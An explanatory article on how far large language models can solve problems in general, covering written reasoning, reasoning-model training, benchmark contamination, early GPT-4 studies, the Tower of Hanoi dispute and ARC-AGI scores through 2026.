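# General problem-solving in large language models, and its limits in memory and self-knowledge

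## What would it mean for a language model to solve problems in general?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and is then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. One model can translate a contract, write a computer program and work through a geometry problem. Earlier AI programs mostly did one job each. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. General problem-solving is the ability to handle problems of any kind, including kinds that training did not cover. People disagree about how far language models have this ability, partly because they mean different things by "general" and partly because a model's results depend heavily on how it runs.

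### How a model works on a problem

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Its context is the text and images it can take into account at one moment, including the user's question, any documents that came with it, and whatever the model has written so far. The maximum size of the context is called the context window. To produce a reply, the model passes the context through a fixed stack of layers. Some layers move information between token positions and others process the information at each position. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the context, and the calculation repeats for each new token, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

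The model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units, govern this calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the training that sets them into two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and gives it a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model, so what a user types doesn't change them.

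A language model can do more in a single pass than look up a stored answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the researchers found a pattern of activations (the temporary numbers the network computes, layer by layer, from the context) that stood for Texas. When they suppressed this pattern and put in a California pattern from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had reached "Austin" by combining two facts without writing down the intermediate one, although a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so the finding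 shows that such unwritten steps occur but not how common they are. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another example, in which the same model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit.

A language model can do two steps in a single pass through its layers, but not a long series of steps, because the number of layers is fixed. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a problem about rotating an object that can be in any of 60 orientations. The prompt gives the starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table of what each rotation does to each orientation, and the model has to name the final orientation. Solving the problem means looking up the result of the first rotation, using that to look up the result of the second, and so on down the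 list.

When it could write out its steps, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. The researchers then deleted the written steps, or replaced them with filler of the same length, and made the model answer immediately. Under these conditions, no model in the test scored above 3%, compared with 1.7% for random guessing.

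Each intermediate orientation the model writes down becomes part of the context, so the next pass needs to do only one more look-up. Without writing, the model has to do every look-up in a single pass through its layers. Small networks that He and colleagues trained from scratch on the same kind of task could follow about 8 items with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) that writes T intermediate steps can in principle solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Without written steps, the same network can handle only problems that can be broken into parallel work.

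Many ordinary problems depend partly on written steps. In the *Ceiling of a Task* experiments, erasing those steps lowered the open models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, but they still got 13% to 33% right.

### Where information can sit

A model at work therefore has three places for information, and they differ mainly in how long they last.

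| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts and skills from training | Until the developer trains the model again |
| Context | The question, supporting material and the model's own writing | Until the session ends or software removes it |
| Activations | Intermediate results, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example | No longer than the context that gives rise to them |

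Later passes through the network can use activations from earlier positions in the text, but information moves only upwards through the layers. A result computed at the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. Software can also discard the activations and recompute them from the text. Because activations are produced from the context and the weights, they don't give the model a separate place to store information long term.

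### Reasoning models and the harness

The intermediate steps a model writes out are called written reasoning, or chain of thought. At first, users had to ask for them with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to produce long written reasoning before every answer, often hidden from the user.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full recipe for one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from an ordinary pre-trained model. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward for being right (plus a reward for laying out the response in the required format). Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training method then compared each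 attempt's reward r with those of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right attempt gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the weights to make attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's written reasoning also grew steadily longer, and it checked its work and backtracked more often, though no human had demonstrated either.

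The recipe needs questions whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the experimental version, whose reward training focused on reasoning problems, remained limited at writing and at open-domain question answering (factual questions on any subject). DeepSeek added other kinds of training to produce the model it released. Gains from rewarding right answers to reasoning problems do not automatically extend to other tasks.

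A model also usually runs inside software, called a harness, that controls its input, which tools it can use and what carries over from one step to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software "scaffolding". A harness can let a model search the web, run a program or save a note to a file. The note remains after the session ends, but it can affect the model's next answer only if the harness puts it back into the context.

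A harness can determine whether a model succeeds. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a test made of small video games that come without instructions. On one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness handcrafted by researchers. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves, which requires no problem-solving by a model. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and may partly reflect the ability of the people who wrote the harness.

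### Breadth and efficiency

People often call a system general when it does many kinds of task well. A large collection of exams and coding tests measures this breadth. "General" can also mean that a system readily learns new things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gave this second idea its best-known form by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The definition accounts for what a system starts with (its priors), how much experience it needs, how far new situations differ from that experience, and the range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

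A system can be skilled at many tasks without any ability to learn a new one. Chollet's example is a table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of game situations and, in a new situation, returns the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well. A system with tables for a thousand games would still be unable to play another until somebody filled a table for it. A person who had never played any of these games would start with no skill, but would need only a tiny fraction of the data to become competent at the new one.

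Some real systems have come close to the table. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet argues that enough data can produce skill at almost anything, so skill alone is weak evidence of how a system will cope with what its makers did not foresee. He therefore wants test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system, since a developer who knows the task can build in the solution.

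*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form on Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Breadth also matters. Someone who needs a contract translated has no reason to care how much text the model was trained on, and Chollet agrees that task performance is the right measure when the task is all one wants. Efficiency matters when the work is unlike anything anyone prepared for. *ARC-AGI-3* combines breadth and efficiency by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Other definitions, and the schemes for scoring them, put more weight on breadth.

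It is hard to measure how efficiently a language model learns. A model may work out the rule of a new puzzle from only three examples in its context, but it has already been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. That training may count as general background or as practice at this kind of puzzle, depending on how closely the text resembled the puzzle, which outsiders usually cannot find out.

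### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It inflates measures of both breadth and efficiency, because the model can recall answers that it appears to work out.

Test problems get into training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the solutions, practice sets that imitate the test, web crawlers that copy the test's own files, and developers who deliberately include test items to climb a ranking. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that questions sent to a company's closed model during testing may end up in that company's training data, and that larger models often write training data for smaller ones, which makes contamination even harder to avoid. Restricting access to a test offers only limited protection,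 because copies spread quickly through forums and derivative datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

Contamination is hardest to catch when the training data poses the same task as a test problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all the post-training data but only 1% of the pre-training data. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the competition site CodeForces. The standard filters, which mostly look for matching strings, removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

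The team then trained the model on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half it had not seen. Accuracy on a separate test of detective puzzles did not change, but the model was close to guessing there, so the comparison is weak. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the team's estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. These were small models, and the team's search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the figures indicate how much contamination can raise scores but cannot be subtracted from any published score. They show that a model can improve on a test, including on questions it has not seen, without improving at the ability the test is supposed to measure.

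Nobody outside the company can run such a search for most leading models, so the evidence is indirect. One method is to test a model on problems that appeared after its training data was collected. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, showed a "cliff like decline" on the medium and hard problems of new programming competitions. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for the numbers in the foundation's puzzles when the prompt had not mentioned colours. This suggests that the model was familiar with the puzzle format, though not necessarily with the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that test makers now commonly keep a private set of problems and replace the public ones regularly. A good result on private or recent problems is much better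 evidence of generality than the same result on an old public test.

Whether language models can solve problems in general depends on three questions. Can they solve new problems, whose answers testers have tried to keep out of the training data? Can they retain information that is not written down and build on it from one task to the next, even though their weights stay fixed and their activations do not last? Can they recognise what they do not know, even though they produce a next token whether or not their weights contain the answer?

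## What did the early studies of GPT-4 show?

In March 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. All 14 authors worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and had spent months experimenting with GPT-4 before its release. Critics replied that nobody could tell whether the model had solved new problems or repeated what it had read. Over the next two years, other researchers tried to find out with controlled experiments.

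### The "Sparks" experiments

The Microsoft team took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists. The statement describes a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), the team defined AGI as a system with such broad abilities at or above human level. Neither definition includes a way to measure these abilities, so the team had to choose its own tests.

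Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, but problems that were in GPT-4's training data could have inflated its scores. In interviews for *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the American radio programme This American Life, the researchers studying GPT-4 said they had invented their own tasks instead, looking for questions that nobody had posted online.

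One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, then added the laptop, the bottle and the nail. Its answer accounted for the objects' shapes and the fragility of the eggs.

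Another task was to draw a unicorn. The version of GPT-4 that the team tested could produce only text, so Bubeck asked it for a program in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. The drawing was crude, with an oval body and rectangles for legs, but recognisable. Ece Kamar, a co-author, suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the code. The researchers therefore deleted the lines that drew the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked GPT-4, in a new session, to add a horn to the altered code. GPT-4 put it on the head. This was a better test than the original drawing because a memorised program would not have shown where the head was in the altered one.

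The team asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and it wrote one. The proof is more than two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks, so only the verse was new. Velez's *An Overview of Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* summarises the team's conclusion that GPT-4 was considerably better at mathematics than earlier models, but far below experts and unable to do research. Later models can do mathematical research.

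### Where GPT-4 failed

The clearest failure was in short arithmetic problems. The researchers gave GPT-4 sums of two products, such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, and had it answer immediately. GPT-4 got 58% right when all four numbers were between 0 and 9. Accuracy fell to 16% for numbers between 10 and 19, 12% for 20 to 39, and zero for 99 to 199. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write down the intermediate steps first, accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200.

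Bubeck and colleagues took this as a sign that a model producing one word at a time cannot plan ahead. A simpler explanation is that any such model can do only a limited number of steps without writing them down.

*Goat* (2023), which presents a small model trained specially for arithmetic, reports that writing out the steps improved GPT-4's multiplication and division of large numbers only marginally. GPT-4 misaligned digits, miscopied numbers, and made mistakes when multiplying a long number by a single digit. It could usually add two 16-digit numbers, but failed on most sums of a 16-digit and an 8-digit number, possibly because it split the two numbers into tokens differently. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 83.5% of a broader set of arithmetic problems, about ten percentage points more than ChatGPT.

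Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero later managed the long chains of correct calculation that competition mathematics requires, but they still made occasional slips. *Semantic Deception* (2025), a study of addition problems with misleading wording, reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 once worked out which sum to do, 34825 + 6071, but answered 9496 instead of 40896. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such errors happened.

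GPT-4 also failed at writing texts in which the beginning has to suit the end. The Microsoft team asked for a poem whose last sentence repeats the words of the first in reverse order, with both sentences grammatical. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense backwards. To succeed, it needed to find a reversible sentence before writing anything. Second Thoughts' *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* describes a similar failure. When asked for digits that together form a prime number, GPT-4 chose 2, 3 and 7 before checking that they worked, then declared 237 prime, although it equals 3 × 79.

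A reasoning model can try out several sets of digits, or several opening lines, and discard the bad ones before the user sees a reply. Models can also do some planning without writing a draft. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it often had candidate rhyme words active before it began the line that would end with one of them. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore still plan, though GPT-4 planned poorly.

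The Microsoft team named a number of abilities that GPT-4 would need to become more generally intelligent:

- calibrated confidence, meaning that it is right as often as it claims to be
- long-term memory
- continual learning, so that it can update itself after training
- adaptation to a particular person or organisation
- planning, and the conceptual leaps that some problems require
- transparency and consistency
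- resistance to the fallacies and irrationality found in human writing
- less sensitivity to how the user words a question

The 1994 definition includes learning from experience, so GPT-4 lacked part of what the team meant by intelligence. The team also thought that progress might require going beyond next-word prediction. Developers instead kept next-word prediction and added training that rewards correct answers. This training has helped most with planning and multi-step calculation, but it does not by itself give a model long-term memory or let it keep learning afterward.

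### Was the evidence good enough?

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments. The team had used a version of GPT-4 that had not yet had safety training, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times article syndicated in Khaleej Times. This is a serious problem for the individual results but matters less for the general claim, since anyone could give the released GPT-4 similar tasks.

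Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how GPT-4 worked or what data it was trained on. In an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, he compared this to a stranger demanding scientific credit for an idea while refusing to explain it. His objection holds because, without the training data, the team could only guess which of its tasks were new, and some clearly were not. One question, about where two men expect to find a cat that one of them has moved, follows a well-known psychological test that probably appeared in many versions in GPT-4's training data. The result with the unicorn's missing horn is harder to attribute to training data, because the researchers had made that change themselves.

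The team also chose which conversations to publish. A striking answer shows that GPT-4 could solve a problem at least once, but readers cannot tell from a selection how often it would have failed at similar ones. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of big companies using the research format for publicity. He pointed out that the team admits in the introduction that its approach is subjective and informal, and may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Kamar told the newspaper that the behaviour the team had seen was not always consistent.

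Microsoft, which employed the authors, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by then and stood to gain from a favourable verdict. That is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't make the results false. Several of the authors say they began as sceptics, and they published GPT-4's failures in arithmetic and planning along with its successes. Their experiments are best read as evidence that GPT-4 could do some things few people had expected, but only weak evidence of how reliably it could do them.

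### Tasks with altered rules

Four months later, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reported a more rigorous test, which took 11 tasks that language models could do and changed a rule in each. A model should do about as well under the new rule if it had learned a general method, but worse if it depended on familiar cases.

Their simplest example is adding two-digit numbers in base 9. The digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine rather than ten, so 25 + 16 makes 42 instead of 41. The method is the same as the one children learn for ordinary addition. The researchers also checked that the models understood the change, for instance by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those questions right.

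The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98% (base 10) | 39% (base 9) |
| Working out what a Python program outputs | 74% | 25% (list positions start at 1 instead of 0) |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | 88% | 54% (knights and bishops swap places) |
| Completing a trio of cards in the game SET | 100% | 61% (one matching rule reversed) |
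| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | 99% | 83% (premises contradict common sense) |

GPT-4's score of 54% on the chess openings was little better than guessing, since half of them were legal, even though it could always say where the knights and bishops now stood. In most other tasks it did worse under the altered rule but still clearly better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation are the ends of a continuum and that GPT-4 was doing some of both.

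Worked examples helped a great deal. After one example, GPT-4 got 48% of the base-9 sums right, and after 16 it got 88%. In base 8 it reached almost 100%. Much of the original gap therefore came from GPT-4 not applying a method that it could learn from a few examples. The improvement levelled off, though, and accuracy in base 10 stayed at almost 100% throughout.

All the models Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Arithmetic is not obviously easier in base 16, so practice during training is the likely reason. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an altered task may sometimes be harder in itself, as when a musician must recall a tune and then shift it to another key. They add that the models may have seen some of the altered rules in training, which would make the true gap between the usual and altered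 tasks larger. They hypothesize that people could adapt fully given enough time.

All of this predates reasoning models. GPT-4 had only a short instruction to think step by step.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Two years later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), keeping each puzzle's rules fixed while making the puzzle larger. Their best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, and ten need 1,023.

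The models had to list every move without running any code, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both failed completely on the largest. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

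Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The team concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. One objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit allows 12 disks, or 13 at most. That would explain failures on very large towers, and the Apple team later dropped those with more than 12 disks. It cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that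 models cut their answers short because they expect them to be too long. Some models do say this in their output. But the Apple team found that models typically made an illegal move long before the end, after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks, which is a mistake rather than a shortened answer.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one had ended. The model still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

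Lawsen also argued that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one, since a tiny error rate per token can ruin a long answer. The same is true of errors per move. A model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time would solve about 18% of eight-disk puzzles, which matches DeepSeek-R1's result. It would also solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles. A small, constant risk of error can therefore look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

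The Apple team replied that R1 still failed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but this doesn't answer the point, because a model can make mistakes without randomness. Another of their findings does suggest that a constant risk of error wasn't the only cause of failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so it seems to have become less reliable on the larger puzzle.

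The Apple team made a plain error in its River Crossing test by counting models' failures on puzzles that have no solution. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs. The team has since removed the impossible versions, and points out that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair version easily when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried it, so that failure was a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general. Gemini also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had real trouble only with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

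Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. A model that can run code could therefore produce all 32,767 moves without writing them out. The Apple team considers this beside the point, because it wanted to know whether models can carry out a long series of steps on their own. Its finding still holds for the models it tested, which could not do so reliably even when given the method. But the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and programs that solve it are common online. Neither a model's success in writing such a program nor its failure to list every move shows whether it can solve a puzzle it has never seen.

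## Can models solve puzzles unlike anything in their training?

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that Chollet began in 2019, when he defined intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now develops the series and tests new models on it. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private, so models should not be able to pass by recalling answers. By December 2026 the strongest models had nearly solved the first two versions, and the top score on the third had risen from below 1% to 81% in less than nine months.

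### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. A task typically shows two to six pairs of grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, including one that removes everything except the largest structure. For that rule, the first pair might start with a small red shape, a small blue shape and a large green one, and end with only the green shape. "Keep the green shape" would fit that pair equally well, so a second pair might rule that out by keeping a large red shape and removing a small green one.

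The tasks draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that an object holds together when it moves, so vocabulary and facts don't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps, such as applying several rules in order. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

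Language models made little progress on these puzzles until developers trained them to reason in writing. In March 2026, more than six years after ARC-AGI-1 was released, models that answer immediately still did poorly on it, although they had trained on vastly more text than the models of 2019. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first language models to do well on it. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster. When ARC Prize reviewed its 2025 competition, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

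The foundation also runs a yearly competition for open-source systems that work without internet access. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody had ever reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. In the 2026 results, published on 4 December, four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen came first of 3,543 teams with 91.25%, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the Fields Model Initiative, the Austrian non-profit project that worked with Chen.

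A system can do well on the grid puzzles without being good at anything else. Cognizant, an IT company, trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. The network has 75 million weights, compared with billions in a typical language model, and was trained on no text. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76% of the public test tasks in ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved only about 17%. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore poor evidence of general ability unless we know how the system got it.

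### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games, all designed by humans. ARC Prize introduced them in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026), which describes them as having no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

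In the game cd82, for instance, one key rotates a container and another pours paint from it, and the container's direction determines where the paint goes. The aim is to reproduce a small target picture shown in the top-left corner of the screen. A player has to discover both the goal and how the controls work.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing games and from the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Pressing keys at random almost never solves a level, except for some introductory ones.

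Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of a leak because the games are sent to the companies' servers. It reserves the last 55 for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, because the foundation had concluded that the public and private puzzles in its earlier tests were too similar.

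### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as how many levels it completes. For each level, the formula is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level. If it takes twice as many actions it gets 25%, and if it takes ten times as many it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

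The cap on each level's score stops a model from making up for bad levels with a shortcut on one level. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which allows 132%. The discrepancy affects only levels on which a model beats the human baseline, and a game's overall score can't exceed 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level. A model finishes the first level in 20 actions, takes 40 on each of the next two, and never completes the fourth. It earns 100%, 25% and 25% on the three levels, which gives

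(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

for the game. A model that completed only the introductory level of every such game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%. An average below 1% therefore means that a model usually failed even the first level or took several times as many actions as a person.

Published accounts of the human baseline differ, apparently because the foundation changed it soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, from March, describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, with no credit for beating that person. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* uses the "upper-median" player among those who finished the level, for example the third-best of four or five. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives the median. The last two descriptions agree, since the third-best of five is the median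 and the third-best of four is the slower of the middle two. The scores from later in 2026 therefore use the median, which is easier to match than the second-best player.

Even so, the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two of them finished, though in many games six or more did. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. Alberto, a technology writer, says in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but a rule requiring two successes out of ten doesn't support that.

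### From below 1% to 81%

The foundation uses what it now calls the Standard harness to compare models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes it as software that carries forward only the notes a model saves. The model gets no tools and no advice about the games. The table shows how the best score under these conditions rose during 2026.

| Date of result | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
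| March | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.5% |
| About 1 June | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% |

The December figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's results. The report also gives 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Higher figures for the same models, up to 100%, come from a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model keep its earlier reasoning between moves.

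The test conditions changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward, whereas the March prompt only told models that their whole reply would be available on the next turn. But the foundation announced the new prompt along with Opus 4.8's score of just 1.5%, so the change probably explains little of the rise. The July scores are harder to compare with each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's objection that the foundation's software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. Neither issue comes close to explaining the increase from 0.5% to 81%.

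Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). This matters because a model can raise its score just by taking fewer actions on levels that earlier models had completed.

GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% cost $26,098 for the 55 games, or about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra's score also depended on how much it reasoned. It got 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the "low" setting and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning turned off.

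In ARC Prize's *Results*, small and open-weight models scored far lower, including some that were good at the older grid puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 57.5% | 0.42% |

The list does not separate the two harnesses, but these scores are low for either one. So a model can be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and still be almost helpless when it has to find the rule by experimenting. In late 2026, only a handful of the largest commercial models could solve new games, so this is not an ability of language models in general.

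Small models can do much better when people build a system around them for these games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. Nobody won the competition's $700,000 grand prize. Earlier in the year, Tufa Labs had won an interim prize from ARC Prize with "The Duck", a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python programs. Such results are partly due to the people who designed the systems.

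### Why models failed, and what changed

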